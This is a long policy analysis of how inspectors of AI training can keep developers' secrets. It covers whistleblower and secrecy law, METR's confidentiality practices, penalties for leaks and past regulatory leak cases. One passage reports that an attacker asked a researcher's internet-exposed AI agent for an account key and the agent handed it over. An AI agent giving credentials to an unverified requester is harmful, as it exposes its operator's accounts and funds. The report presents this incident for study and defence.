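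The EU's Whistleblower Directive protects contractors as well as employees, and since August 2026 it has covered reports of breaches of the AI Act. It protects public disclosure only in limited cases, such as when the authorities have failed to act on a report or the danger is imminent. If Tully went straight to a journalist in April, she would probably have no protection under either law. Both laws also require the report to concern a breach of some legal duty. Until a tools-only rule becomes law, training a general agent is usually legal, so an inspector who found it would have no violation to report.

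A developer's own staff also sign non-disclosure agreements. Sinkewicz (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*, relayed a Wall Street Journal report that the three had allegedly passed confidential information to an outside safety organisation. The researchers replied that working with such groups was part of their jobs. California's 2025 frontier AI law gave whistleblower protection to developers' employees in safety roles, but only for reports to public authorities or inside the company, so talking to an outside evaluator would probably not qualify. Before an inspection begins, the developer should give its staff a written waiver that names the inspectors they may speak to, because otherwise an engineer who points Tully to the tax-filing tasks risks losing her job.

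### Secrecy duties in EU law

A contract binds the people who sign it, usually on terms the developer drafted, while a statutory duty comes with the role. Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission, national authorities and anyone else involved in applying the Act to protect trade secrets, expressly including source code. The authorities may request only data that is strictly necessary, and they must keep it secure and delete it as soon as they no longer need it.

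Officials of the EU AI Office have further duties under Article 339 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which forbids them to disclose information covered by professional secrecy, in particular about companies, their business relations and their costs. The EU's Staff Regulations also forbid unauthorised disclosure of any information that officials receive in the line of duty, unless it is already public. Officials need permission to testify in court about what they learned at work. All these duties continue after they leave. Members of the scientific panel have their own duty of confidentiality under the AI Act, and Article 78 of the Act covers outside experts whom the Commission appoints for a single evaluation.

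If Tully worked for the AI Office and the Act contained a tools-only rule, her finding would go to the Commission without the developer's approval, because she would hold the information in order to enforce the Act. The developer could not widen the definition of confidential information or claim her conclusions as its property. Her duty of confidentiality would not expire after two years.

Article 78 has exceptions for disclosing wrongdoing. It preserves the exception in the EU's trade secrets directive for people who reveal a secret to expose illegal activity in the general public interest, and it leaves duties to give information under criminal law intact. The Staff Regulations also require officials to report wrongdoing. If Tully's superior quietly deleted the tax-filing tasks from her report to please the developer, she would probably have to report that in writing, inside the Commission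 or to the EU's anti-fraud office. If nothing happened within a reasonable time, she could keep her protection if she went to another EU body, such as the Parliament or the Ombudsman, but not if she went to the press.

The European rules cover residual knowledge less precisely than a good contract does. The treaty and the Staff Regulations forbid disclosure, whereas OpenAI's terms also forbid use. Proposing the reward method at a meeting would breach both, but a former official who silently wrote it into her new employer's code might argue that she had disclosed nothing. A tools-only regulator would therefore do well to combine a statutory duty that no developer can rewrite with a short agreement that bans use, lists the particular secrets and sets rules for devices and notes.

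### How METR handles secrets day to day

People break secrecy duties by accident far more easily than on purpose, and most of an evaluator's daily effort to protect secrets goes into preventing accidents. In a February 2026 description of its practice, METR says it sorts information into six confidentiality levels, from public to restricted within METR. Documents and chat channels have the level as a prefix, so nobody has to remember it, and staff can't share a document outside METR unless someone has explicitly marked it as shareable.

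At METR, each unreleased model gets an animal codename, such as "playful-panda". Staff use the codename even when both people in the conversation know which model it is, and they refer to its developer as the "playful-panda lab". Only the researchers evaluating a model can see what it produces, and they work in a private copy of METR's code that their colleagues can't open.

New METR staff undergo background and reference checks, then one-to-one training that includes a live mock interrogation on sensitive subjects. METR also warns them about less obvious slips. A calendar entry can appear on the screen outside a meeting room, and a bet on a public prediction market can reveal inside knowledge. Even saying that METR has no access to a certain model reveals something, because a persistent questioner can rule out models one by one. Staff may compare published results, but METR discourages sweeping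 remarks, such as a claim that no company is close to a given ability, because listeners will assume the speaker has seen the evidence. METR logs slips and near-misses, reviews them afterwards and praises people who handle secrets carefully.

These habits would suit a tools-only inspection. The obvious mistake for Tully would be to book a room under the name "tax developer, agent tasks", which a codename would prevent. The habits do less to prevent deliberate leaks, although an insider can't reveal what colleagues have kept from them. Nor can the habits stop Tully from remembering the reward method in November.

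METR backs the habits with technical controls. Staff sign in with phishing-resistant methods, mostly from approved devices, and can run only approved programs. METR tests and audits its defences at least once a year and gets continuing advice from outside security experts. It also holds a SOC 2 Type I certification, a common standard for service companies. A Type I audit checks whether controls are well designed at one moment. A Type II audit, which checks whether they work over a period of months, would be a better test for an organisation holding training recipes.

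### The two incidents of 2026

In August, METR (2026) disclosed that attackers had targeted it twice that spring. In March, one of its researchers was running AI agents on a personal cloud server that held a key to METR's account for public models. The researcher had used AI to help build the web page that controlled the agents. A flaw in the page silently disabled its login, which left the page open to the internet for several days. An attacker found the page, asked one of the agents for the key and got it. Over three weeks, the attacker used up credits worth about $600,000, which the developer had given METR for free.

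METR was slow to notice because its normal work already involves very heavy usage and many strange error messages. It was not paying for the usage, so no bill or spending limit alerted it. Once it traced the problem, it cut off the researcher's access, replaced the keys and wiped the laptop. It now reviews applications before researchers put them online and has tightened its rules on keeping METR keys or data on personal equipment.

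In early May, METR received a tip that hackers were targeting it, apparently for money and perhaps to get hold of advanced models. The hackers used AI agents to probe METR's public systems for weaknesses and tried to trick staff into revealing passwords. In the same period, METR had accidentally exposed a way to query one of its databases. The database should have held only material from non-sensitive models, but some sensitive output had been included by mistake. An independent security researcher reported the bug, and METR paid them a reward. The hackers had tried the same access point in passing, but METR found no sign that they discovered the bug.

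METR divides the company data it holds into four categories. The table shows what happened to each.

| Category | Examples | March 2026 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | Released results and transcripts | Already public | Already public |
| Generic model access | Unpublished results on public models; keys to those models | Attacker stole and used one key | A bug exposed unpublished results; no sign that the hackers read them |
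| Sensitive model access | Output of private models; hidden reasoning; keys to private models | No sign of access | The same bug exposed some output; no sign that the hackers read it |
| Highly sensitive information | Architectures, training processes, release dates, internal incidents | No sign of access | No sign of access |

No training recipe leaked, as far as METR and its security consultants could tell. In March the internal barriers worked, because the careless researcher had no access to anything sensitive. In May they partly failed, because sensitive output had ended up in the wrong database. METR took the faulty access point offline soon after the tip-off, but restored it a few days later without noticing the bug. Luckily, the hackers didn't try it again.

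METR deserves credit for publishing all this, and it has since hired a head of security and separated its public systems from its internal ones. But these hackers appeared to want money or model access. A competitor or foreign state looking for reward code would probably be more patient, and a tools-only rule would give evaluators much more material from the top category. Both points strengthen the case for keeping such material on the developer's machines.

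### What redaction costs the public

Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to safety, so it gives independent evaluators deep access and lets them share evidence and reasoned conclusions with the public. In METR's November assessment, readers got the conclusions but not most of the key evidence, which Anthropic said could help other developers go faster.

METR still published its main conclusions about risk freely and identified the ones that depended on the missing material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing their contents.

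*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR acknowledged readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them as commercially necessary.

Redactions removed less of substance from an earlier METR report, the Frontier Risk Report. METR wrote that they had hidden nothing important to its conclusions except where the text noted it. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which reviews part of Anthropic's February risk report, drew on a non-public supplement and on five passages missing from the public version. An evaluator that sees the hidden passages is well placed to judge whether the developer was right to remove them, and its contract should let it state that judgment publicly.

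A redaction protects a trade secret if the missing words could help a competitor build a better model, but it hides a finding if they would mainly help the public, customers or a regulator judge the developer. Anthropic's public risk report in August put the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of two. According to Brinsa, Anthropic gave a central estimate just under two in the private version and thought it more likely too high than too low, but then called it plausible that the true figure was above two. That admission would hardly have helped a rival train a model, but it would have shown the public how unsure Anthropic was. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) quotes METR's verdict that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". Anthropic let METR publish that criticism, so its right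 to redact did not amount to a ban on unfavourable conclusions.

Some important findings are also company secrets. METR found no bottleneck, such as a shortage of computing power or data, that was holding back Anthropic's progress, and Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this. A detailed account of what limits a leading developer would help rivals decide where to spend their money, but it would also help a government decide how urgently to act. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI means AI repeatedly improving itself), Mowshowitz (2026) accepted some redactions as necessary to get the report at all, but backed a proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full evidence. When a passage is both secret and important, sending it to a public body bound to secrecy seems better than either publishing or withholding it. Transluce's pilot sends its unredacted findings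 to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but the Foundation controls the company under assessment, so the committee is a weak substitute for a regulator.

Apollo Research's terms with OpenAI focus on showing readers what is missing from Apollo's reports. The terms that Mowshowitz quotes rule out redactions made simply because a finding is unfavourable. They also let Apollo explain how redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them. Each report will list the questions Apollo could not answer. Apollo calls these "meta-transparency" rights and regards them as essential.

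Within three weeks of announcing the pilot, Apollo was describing the limits of its work. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that, by Apollo's account, OpenAI had narrowed the pilot in ways that might prevent a definite answer on whether its models could act against users. Apollo was therefore able to use its right to complain, which would have required permission under OpenAI's 2025 wording because that wording made the agreement's terms confidential. But complaining about limited access doesn't supply the missing answer. Apollo's terms are a reasonable minimum for voluntary work, but a tools-only rule also needs someone other than the developer to decide which redactions are justified.

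That person would have a fairly easy job with Tully's report. The sentence "about a tenth of the training tasks reward the model for filing complete tax returns without human help" should stay, because it is the whole finding and a competitor could guess almost all of it. The developer may black out the formula for crediting partial progress, because it would save a competitor months of experiments and readers can understand the violation without it. If the developer asked to replace the finding with "some training tasks raised questions of interpretation", it would be using secrecy to change the result.

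## Penalties and compensation for leaks

If Joan Tully gave a rival the tax developer's method for crediting partial progress, the consequences would depend on who employed her, what she intended and how much the developer could prove. No law yet specifically covers inspectors of AI training, and each existing trade secret law applies to only some of these inspectors.

### Criminal penalties in the United States

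Federal staff who break the Trade Secrets Act can face dismissal, up to a year in prison and a fine. The U.S. Code (2010) usually limits an individual's fine for an offence of this grade to $100,000, but the same section lets a court instead impose up to twice what the offender gained or the victim lost. An official who sold a secret for $5 million could therefore, in theory, be fined $10 million. Prosecutors must show that the official disclosed the information and knew that a law, a regulation or agency policy forbade it, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Protection Of Government Property*.

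The Act has a gap that matters for the revolving door. The U.S. Code's *Disclosure of confidential information generally* (2021) covers a person who reveals a secret while "being" a federal officer or employee. If Tully inspected the developer for a US agency in March, resigned, and told the rival in November, her lawyer could argue that the Act no longer covered her. Congress has closed this gap in the law on inspecting egg products, where the U.S. Code's *Prohibited acts* forbids officials to reveal trade secrets while they hold office "or thereafter".

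The Trade Secrets Act also excludes most private inspectors, though it covers company staff on a formal exchange programme with the government. Developers can't enforce it themselves because, as the U.S. Department of Justice notes, the Supreme Court held in Chrysler v. Brown that it gives companies no right to sue. Prosecutors rarely use it. TRAC, which compiles data on federal prosecutions, had listed two cases for the 2026 fiscal year by August.

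US drug law has better wording. Section 331(j) of the U.S. Code forbids "any person" from using a company's trade secret for their own advantage or revealing it. A former official or outside expert who used a drug maker's method without revealing it would therefore break the law. The U.S. Code's *Penalties* provides for up to a year in prison, or three years for a repeat offence or an intent to defraud or mislead. Section 331(j) protects only information acquired under the drug law's own powers, so it doesn't cover training recipes, but a tools-only law could copy its wording.

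Trade secret theft is a separate federal crime that anyone can commit. The maximum sentence is ten years in prison, or 15 if the offender means to benefit a foreign government. A company that takes part in a domestic theft can be fined up to $5 million or three times the secret's value, whichever is more. That value includes the research costs the company avoided, according to the full text of the law as reproduced by WIPO, the UN agency for intellectual property.

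Prosecutors have more to prove for theft, however. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Stealing Trade Secrets and Economic Espionage* (2024), prosecutors must show that the accused knew what they were taking, intended someone other than the owner to benefit economically, and intended or knew that the owner would be harmed. Tully would meet all three conditions if she sold the reward code to the rival. She probably wouldn't if she gave it to a journalist in April because she thought the public should know. Nor would she be guilty of theft if a burglar took her notes, or if in November she suggested the method without realising where she had learned it.

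### Suing under the Defend Trade Secrets Act

The developer can sue without proving that Tully meant any harm. Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act, it has to show that she used or disclosed the secret without consent when she knew, or had reason to know, that she had acquired it under a duty of secrecy. The rival is liable too if it knew or should have known where the idea came from.

A court can award the developer's losses plus any of the wrongdoer's gains not already counted in those losses, or it can award a reasonable royalty instead. If the conduct was wilful and malicious, the court can add as much as twice that amount, so $50 million in damages could become $150 million. It can also order the rival to stop using the method, but it can't stop Tully from working there.

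### Britain and the EU

Britain has no general crime of stealing trade secrets. In Oxford v Moss, an English court held that a student who obtained an exam paper in advance had not stolen the information in it, because information was not property under the Theft Act. The National Security Act 2023 allows up to 14 years in prison for disclosing a trade secret on behalf of a foreign power, but the Act wouldn't cover a sale to an ordinary domestic rival. In that case, the tax developer would mostly have to rely on a civil claim for breach of confidence.

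Some British regulators have stronger rules of their own. A person who unlawfully discloses confidential information that the financial regulators obtained in their work can go to prison for up to two years. The rule covers the regulators' current and former staff and the outside experts they instruct, so a similar rule would suit a public body that borrowed inspectors from METR.

The EU's 2016 trade secrets directive gives companies civil remedies and leaves criminal penalties to the member states. Germany's maximum penalty is normally three years in prison, or five in serious cases. Article 78 of the AI Act requires confidentiality but sets no penalty for an inspector who breaches it. An EU official who leaked could lose their job and part of their pension. Officials are immune from legal proceedings over their official acts unless their institution waives the immunity, but selling a secret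 is unlikely to count as one.

| Rule | Official | Contractor | Nonprofit's employee | Professor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Trade Secrets Act | Yes, while in office | Only on the exchange programme | Normally no | Only if an agency employs them |
| US drug law, section 331(j) | Yes, but only for drug-law information | Same | Same | Same |
| US trade secret theft | Yes, if deliberate and for someone's economic benefit | Same | Same | Same |
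| Defend Trade Secrets Act | Yes, except for lawful government activity | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| UK National Security Act | Only for a foreign power | Same | Same | Same |
| UK breach of confidence | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| EU AI Act secrecy duty | Yes | If helping to apply the Act | Same | Same, including panel members |

The METR staff now at Anthropic are in the third column. Apart from their contract, the main US deterrents for them are a theft law that requires proof of intent and a civil claim for more damages than they could pay.

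Congress has already written a rule for the committees that oversee animal experiments at universities and companies, and a similar rule for AI inspectors would fill most of this gap. Each committee includes at least one outsider. The U.S. Code's *Release of trade secrets* (2021) forbids all members, whoever employs them, from revealing the facility's secrets or using them for personal advantage. The penalties are removal from the committee and up to a year in prison, or up to three years if the breach was wilful. Anyone whose business suffers can also sue for all the resulting losses and legal fees. The AI version would bind Tully equally as an official, a contractor or a professor.

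### What the developer has to prove

The developer must first show that the method was a trade secret, which includes showing that it took precautions, such as limiting access and telling people the method was confidential. It must then connect Tully to the rival's use of the method. Unless she copied files, the developer may know only that she once saw the method and that the rival now has it.

That is weak evidence, because the law allows a rival to discover the same thing independently. Suppose there is a 5% chance that Tully passed on the method. If she did, there is a 90% chance that the rival is using it within a year, and if she didn't, there is a 30% chance that the rival has found it alone. When the method turns up at the rival, the chance that she leaked it is:

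(0.05 × 0.9) ÷ (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.3) ≈ 14%

A civil court would need the chance of a leak to be more than 50%. That chance rises to about 70% if the rival's code also contains some arbitrary detail, such as a pointless constant, that had only a 2% chance of matching independently. But people who carry an idea in their heads tend to forget details like that, so residual knowledge rarely leaves such evidence.

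The developer also has to find out what the rival is doing. A court could order the rival to produce its code, but the developer would need grounds for suspicion before it could sue. It must sue within three years of when it discovered the leak, or should have discovered it.

Congress made proof easier for American companies that undergo inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention. A company that claims compensation from the government for leaked secrets has to make an initial case that the inspectors divulged them, and the government then has to disprove it. The court must consider, among other things, "the emergence of technology elsewhere" within a reasonable time after the inspection. Shifting the burden of proof this way is fair when the taxpayer pays, but it would be harsh to apply it to Tully personally, since she could hardly prove that she had told no one.

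A tools-only regulator could discover more leaks than a developer alone. It might hold the sealed list of secrets that Tully saw, and its inspectors would also read the rival's reward code. It could compare the two without showing either company the other's methods. Developers would have to agree to this use of inspection material, but they would all benefit from the protection.

### Whether a leak pays

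Suppose a leak pays Tully $5 million, and discovery would cost her $3 million, counting legal fees, lost earnings and the amount she would pay to avoid prison. If the chance of discovery is 20%, her expected loss is 0.2 × $3 million = $600,000, so she gains $4.4 million on average. Even if discovery were certain, she would gain $2 million.

This calculation assumes that she keeps the payment, but US courts can confiscate the proceeds of trade secret theft. If they did, discovery would cost her $8 million in total. Her expected loss would rise to $1.6 million, which still leaves an average gain of $3.4 million. For the leak to lose her money on average at a 20% chance of discovery, being caught would have to cost her more than $25 million ($5 million ÷ 0.2), which few inspectors have.

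If the secret saves the hiring company $50 million in experiments, the company gains $45 million after paying Tully. The maximum fine for theft would be three times the secret's value, or $150 million. With a 20% chance of that fine, the expected fine is $30 million, and the company still comes out $15 million ahead. If it also risks the maximum civil damages, another $150 million, its expected penalty doubles to $60 million and the deal loses money.

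| What discovery brings | Chance of discovery | Tully's average result | Company's average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tully loses $3 million | 20% | +$4.4 million | +$45 million |
| Tully also forfeits the payment | 20% | +$3.4 million | +$45 million |
| The company also pays a $150 million fine | 20% | +$3.4 million | +$15 million |
| The company also pays $150 million in damages | 20% | +$3.4 million, if anyone still makes the offer | −$15 million |
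| Forfeiture and the fine, but no damages | 40% | +$1.8 million | −$15 million |

In every row, Tully would be better off leaking. The penalties work because the company stops offering to pay. Doubling the chance of discovery harms the company as much as adding the damages. This is a good argument for the regulator's comparison of reward code.

These figures probably overstate the deterrent because they are based on the maximum penalties and on someone being able to prove what the company knew. A rival that hires Tully at a generous salary and never asks about the tax developer may get the method without committing a crime, and its $5 million would then look like ordinary pay.

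### When the leaker cannot pay

A fine goes to the state, so the tax developer would still want compensation. If its secret was worth $300 million and Tully worked for a nonprofit with $20 million in reserves and a $10 million insurance policy, the developer could recover at most a tenth of its loss from the nonprofit, and little more from Tully's own savings. The claim would also bankrupt the nonprofit and end its inspections of other developers.

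Insurance helps mainly with accidental leaks. Professional liability policies usually exclude deliberate wrongdoing, at least for the person who committed it, and some exclude trade secret claims altogether. Insurers would also struggle to price this cover because they have almost no record of leaked training recipes. They might still make inspections safer by refusing to cover an organisation that lets staff keep notes on personal laptops.

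Developers could instead insure one another through a common fund. In the earlier invented example, a screened team of 12 had a 2.6% chance of including someone who would leak. If each team that included a leaker cost the inspected developer $300 million, the fund would need an average of 0.026 × $300 million = $7.8 million per inspection to break even. It would need half as much for a team of six. This is a lot for a small AI company, but its secrets would usually be worth less, so its contribution could be smaller.

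A liability cap would let nonprofits stay in business after an honest mistake. German law caps auditors' liability for breaches of secrecy as well as for bad audits. For the audit of a listed company, the cap is €16 million if the auditor was merely careless, but it doesn't apply if the auditor acted intentionally or with gross negligence. A tools-only law could combine a cap with the common fund. After a careless leak, the evaluator's insurer might pay the first $10 million and the fund would pay the rest. After a deliberate leak, the fund would compensate the developer and then pursue the leaker and any company that had knowingly used the secret.

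### When a government causes the leak

Governments can afford to pay compensation, but a developer may not be able to force them to. The most useful precedent involves the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines in the United States. On 22 August 2000, a day after approving the thyroid drug Unithroid, the FDA put the manufacturer's trade secrets on its website, including the order in which the ingredients are combined. The manufacturer, a small New York company named Jerome Stevens Pharmaceuticals, noticed in December. The last of the material stayed online until 23 January 2001, five months after it first appeared.

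Jerome Stevens sued for more than $1.3 billion, and a lower court dismissed the case. People can sue the US government only where it has consented, and its consent under the Federal Tort Claims Act excludes claims over policy choices and certain deliberate wrongs. In *Jerome Stevens Pharmaceuticals, Inc. v. Food & Drug Administration* (Rogers, 2005), the appeal court revived the claims about the leak for two reasons. Both sides seemed to accept that publishing the secrets was not a policy choice, because federal law forbade it. Misuse of trade secrets was also not on the Act's list of excluded wrongs.

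The ruling let the company try to prove its losses but awarded no money, and the losses looked difficult to prove. The $1.3 billion estimate assumed that Jerome Stevens and one other manufacturer would share 90% of the market, which was possible only if the FDA had forced unapproved competitors out on schedule, but the FDA had extended their deadline. The FDA also said it had checked the competitors' applications and none had used the leaked information. An AI developer whose recipe leaked might likewise struggle to show how much of a rival's progress came from the leak.

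The Federal Tort Claims Act would be less useful against a deliberate leak. It covers government employees acting within their jobs, and selling a secret would normally fall outside Tully's job. The Act also excludes independent contractors, so if a public body hired METR under contract and one of METR's staff accidentally put the reward code online, the developer might have no claim against the government.

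A second possibility is the Fifth Amendment, which requires compensation when the government takes private property for public use. The Supreme Court held in Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto that this can apply when a company gives an agency its secrets with a reasonable expectation of confidentiality and the agency then discloses them. But the disclosure has to be authorised, so an official publication might qualify, while a rogue inspector's sale of the secrets would not. The government can also avoid paying if the company voluntarily exchanged the secrets for a government benefit, which might include a licence granted in return for an optional inspection.

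The Congressional Research Service's *Vanda Pharmaceuticals, Inc. v. United States* (2026) explains that another drug maker, Vanda, recently made this argument when it accused the FDA of passing the company's secrets to makers of generic drugs. Vanda lost in January 2025, partly because the FDA itself had proposed some of the specifications and partly because the company had revealed the rest in a patent application. Its appeal is pending. Developers could prepare for similar disputes by keeping a record of which ideas were theirs before the inspector arrived.

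The American law on chemical weapons inspections is far more generous. The US government waives its immunity so that companies can sue it for leaks by international inspectors, whom it neither employs nor controls. It then tries to recover the money. Foreign companies that knowingly encouraged an inspector to leak face at least ten years of sanctions, including a ban on loans from US banks. The OPCW, which carries out the inspections, pays nothing under its *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*, although its director-general can waive a leaker's immunity from prosecution in serious cases. The Australian Government (1994) instead protected its taxpayers with a section of its chemical weapons law under which Australia is not liable for what the OPCW does.

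The American approach seems better for a tools-only rule. A state that compels a developer to reveal its training recipe should compensate it for leaks by anyone the state appoints, including staff borrowed from a nonprofit. The state can pay at once and then spend years pursuing the culprit, whereas a small developer might go out of business before recovering its losses.

### Whether heavy liability drives inspectors away

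Unlimited liability for mistakes would deter honest people from becoming inspectors much more than long prison sentences for selling secrets would. Suppose an inspector earns $200,000 a year and has a 1% chance each year of accidentally causing a leak for which she would owe $3 million. Her expected liability is $30,000 a year, or 15% of her salary. Few researchers would accept that on top of turning down developers' offers to double their pay.

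Fear of penalties could also make inspections worse. An inspector who might lose her house over a careless note has a reason to take fewer notes, leave the most sensitive files unopened and accept every redaction. It is unknown how many people liability would deter from becoming inspectors, because today's AI evaluators work under private contracts and few of the terms are public. But these objections are much stronger against personal liability for accidents than against prison for deliberate leaks.

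US law protects federal employees from personal negligence claims over their official work, so the injured party has to sue the government instead. Private inspectors could have the same protection. An inspector who repeatedly ignored the security rules would lose their access and perhaps their career, which should be enough to encourage care. Inspectors would still fear wrongful accusations, so prosecutors should have to prove intent, and the public body should pay for an inspector's defence unless a court convicts them.

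### Leaks and wrong findings

Liability for a leak should not extend to an honest mistake in a report. If Tully wrongly calls the tax-filing tasks a violation, the developer may lose customers, and if she wrongly clears them, the public may get the kind of agent the law forbids. But only the developer is likely to have both a large, measurable loss and the lawyers to claim it. If it could sue over mistakes, Tully would have a reason to decide doubtful cases in its favor.

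US courts have treated claims over faulty investigations differently from claims over leaks. The government's lawyer could cite two earlier claims over faulty investigations to defend the lower court's result, but Rogers distinguished both. In one, a building contractor blamed a negligent audit for his suspension from government work. In the other, Chilean fruit growers blamed a botched laboratory cyanide test for the FDA's ban on their fruit. Both claims failed because the harm came from a policy decision that followed the investigation, whereas Jerome Stevens's alleged harm came directly from the publication of its secrets.

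Developers still need some protection from wrong findings. An appeal, in which a second inspector rereads the disputed files before the regulator imposes a penalty, would correct mistakes without bankrupting the inspector who made them. Deliberate falsehood deserves punishment, and section 331 of the drug law again offers a model. Certain accredited private inspectors of medical device makers commit an offence if they knowingly put false information in a report or leave out material facts. Under a similar rule, Tully would not be punished for mistakenly calling the tax-filing tasks a violation, but she would be if she left them out to please a future employer.

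## Four leaks from audit, bank, drug and health regulators

Nobody has publicly accused an inspector of leaking an AI training recipe, so the best evidence on how such a leak might happen comes from older regulators. Court papers and agency orders describe in detail four American cases, which involve an audit regulator, a central bank, a drug agency and the agency that runs Medicare, the public health insurance for older people. In all but the drug case, the secrets passed between friends who had worked for the same regulator.

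### KPMG and the audit regulator's lists

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects only some of an audit firm's work and keeps its choices secret until it notifies the firm. KPMG, one of the four largest accounting firms, badly wanted better inspection results. In 2013 the PCAOB had found deficiencies in 46% of the KPMG audits it examined (23 of 50), up from 34% the year before.

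KPMG admitted the facts in *In the Matter of KPMG LLP* (2019), an order from the SEC, the US securities regulator. In 2015 the firm hired Brian Sweet, who had been on the PCAOB team inspecting KPMG. On his last day at the PCAOB, Sweet copied his files to a personal hard drive. They included the list of KPMG audits due for inspection that year, the areas the inspectors would focus on and the criteria for choosing audits. At lunch on his first day at KPMG, his new colleagues asked him about the inspections. Sweet testified that David Middendorf, who ran the firm's audit quality group, told him the next day to remember where his paycheck came from. Soon afterwards Sweet handed over the list.

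Sweet also pressed KPMG to hire Cynthia Holder, a friend who was still at the PCAOB. She sent him confidential material before KPMG made her an offer, and she joined the firm that August. Their next source was Jeffrey Wada, a PCAOB inspections leader who was angry about missing a promotion. In March 2016 he phoned Holder and read out the names of 13 KPMG clients due for inspection. He gave her a preliminary list of the 2017 inspections in January 2017 and a final list of 47 names in February. Prosecutors said that by then he was hoping for a job at KPMG too.

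The 2015 list arrived too late for KPMG to change much, because the firm had already locked its working papers for all but two of the audits. The 2016 list came in time, because auditors were then allowed 45 days after issuing a report to finish assembling their files. Sweet, Holder and others used those days to re-review the audits of seven banks on Wada's list and suggest revisions. A senior partner, David Britt, told colleagues that the work was routine.

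KPMG's inspection results improved sharply. In 2016 the PCAOB did not criticize how the firm had audited banks' general reserves against bad loans, which had been a regular weakness, and it cited two of the revised audits as examples to learn from. After the leak came to light, the PCAOB inspected audits of ten other banks as replacements and found deficiencies in the work on loan reserves at six of them. The contrast suggests that advance notice made the original inspection nearly worthless, though the inspectors may have looked harder the second time.

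KPMG also used the leaked papers to compete for business. When a partner was preparing a pitch to a Spanish bank, Sweet sent him the PCAOB's confidential comments on another firm's audit of a different Spanish bank.

Middendorf told his colleagues that the final list was "too good not to use". Another KPMG partner exposed the scheme in February 2017. Sweet had warned her about a coming inspection, which made her suspect that the firm had inside information. Her concerns reached the firm's management, who reported the matter to the PCAOB.

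In June 2019 KPMG agreed to pay the SEC $50 million in a settlement that also covered charges that its auditors had cheated on training exams. Prosecutors had charged six people. Holder and three KPMG partners (Sweet, Britt and Thomas Whittle) pleaded guilty, and a jury convicted Middendorf and Wada of wire fraud. The judge sentenced Middendorf to a year and a day in prison and Wada to nine months, but both stayed free while they appealed. Holder served eight months. All six convictions were later thrown out because of a ruling in the Medicare case.

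### Goldman Sachs and the New York Fed's papers

Bank supervisors write assessments of the banks they examine, and it is illegal to use or disclose this confidential supervisory information without permission. Business Standard reported that Rohit Bansal had worked for the Federal Reserve for about eight years before he joined the investment bank Goldman Sachs in 2014. His new boss, Joseph Jiampietro, advised small and medium-sized banks on how to deal with their regulators.

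Bansal got papers from Jason Gross, a friend who still worked at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. The Federal Reserve alleged that Jiampietro started asking for confidential information during Bansal's job interviews, according to American Banker. Jiampietro, a former adviser to a bank regulator, had signed at least one client letter acknowledging that Goldman could not receive such material without permission.

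Goldman gained an advantage in selling advice. ThinkAdvisor's *Goldman Fined $36M for Using Secret Fed Data to Score Deals* (2016) describes the Federal Reserve's main example, in which Jiampietro and Bansal used one bank's confidential stress test information to seek business from another. This is among the closest parallels in the four cases to Joan Tully's position, because her new employer would also use one company's secrets, learned through an inspection, to get ahead in the same market.

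Goldman caught the leak itself. Its investigators found leaked New York Fed documents on Jiampietro's desk (Protess, 2016). The bank fired both men and notified the Federal Reserve.

In November 2015 Bansal and Gross pleaded guilty to misdemeanour theft of confidential information, and the Federal Reserve (2015) barred Bansal from banking for life. Both men received probation. Goldman paid $50 million to New York State and $36.3 million to the Federal Reserve (2016). Jiampietro's lawyer told Fortune (2016) that his client had never requested confidential supervisory information from anyone or used it for anyone's benefit. The Federal Reserve permanently barred Jiampietro from banking in April 2022.

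New York State's regulator described another failed safeguard. The New York Fed had barred Bansal from working for a particular bank until early 2015 because he had helped supervise it. Goldman knew about the restriction but assigned him to that bank's business anyway. Such a restriction depends heavily on the new employer, which has the most to gain from ignoring it.

### The FDA chemist who traded on drug decisions

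Cheng Yi Liang kept the confidential information he saw at the FDA to himself. He had worked there as a chemist since 1996, in an office that assessed the quality of new drugs. According to the Justice Department, his job gave him access to a password-protected internal system where he could follow applications before the FDA announced its decisions.

Liang bought a company's shares when he expected an approval and bet against the company when he expected a rejection. BioSpace's *Former FDA Chemist Gets 5 Years for Insider Trading* reports that he traded in more than two dozen companies between July 2006 and March 2011. His profits and avoided losses totaled just over $3.77 million.

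The FDA's controls relied on Liang to be honest. Staff had to declare their finances, but he left the profits off his forms. He also traded through accounts in his relatives' names, so a check of his own holdings would have shown little.

Investigators found the FDA insider by tracing his stock trades, according to the National Consumers League's *FDA insider sentenced for stock trades*. They then installed monitoring software on his work computer, which recorded him looking at files on Viibryd, an antidepressant awaiting approval, around the time he was buying shares in its maker.

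Liang pleaded guilty to securities fraud and making false statements. In March 2012 a judge sentenced him to five years in prison, the Justice Department (2012) announced, and he had to forfeit $3.7 million. His prison term was the longest of the four cases. No company had hired him or paid him for information, so none faced a penalty.

### The Medicare leak to David Blaszczak

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) decides how much the US government pays for medical treatments. A payment cut can quickly lower the share price of a company that sells the treatment. Christopher Worrall had worked at CMS since 1999. From 2012 he was in the office of the director responsible for Medicare, where he had broad access to confidential discussions about payments.

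Worrall's friend David Blaszczak had left CMS in 2005 and become a "political intelligence" consultant, selling investors predictions of what the government would do. KFF Health News reports that the two met for lunch, golf and baseball games, and that investigators repeatedly traced Blaszczak's tips to a meeting with Worrall. Blaszczak often offered to help Worrall find a lucrative private job in return for information, according to the Justice Department's *Four Defendants Sentenced Following Convictions At Trial For Stealing Confidential Government Information*.

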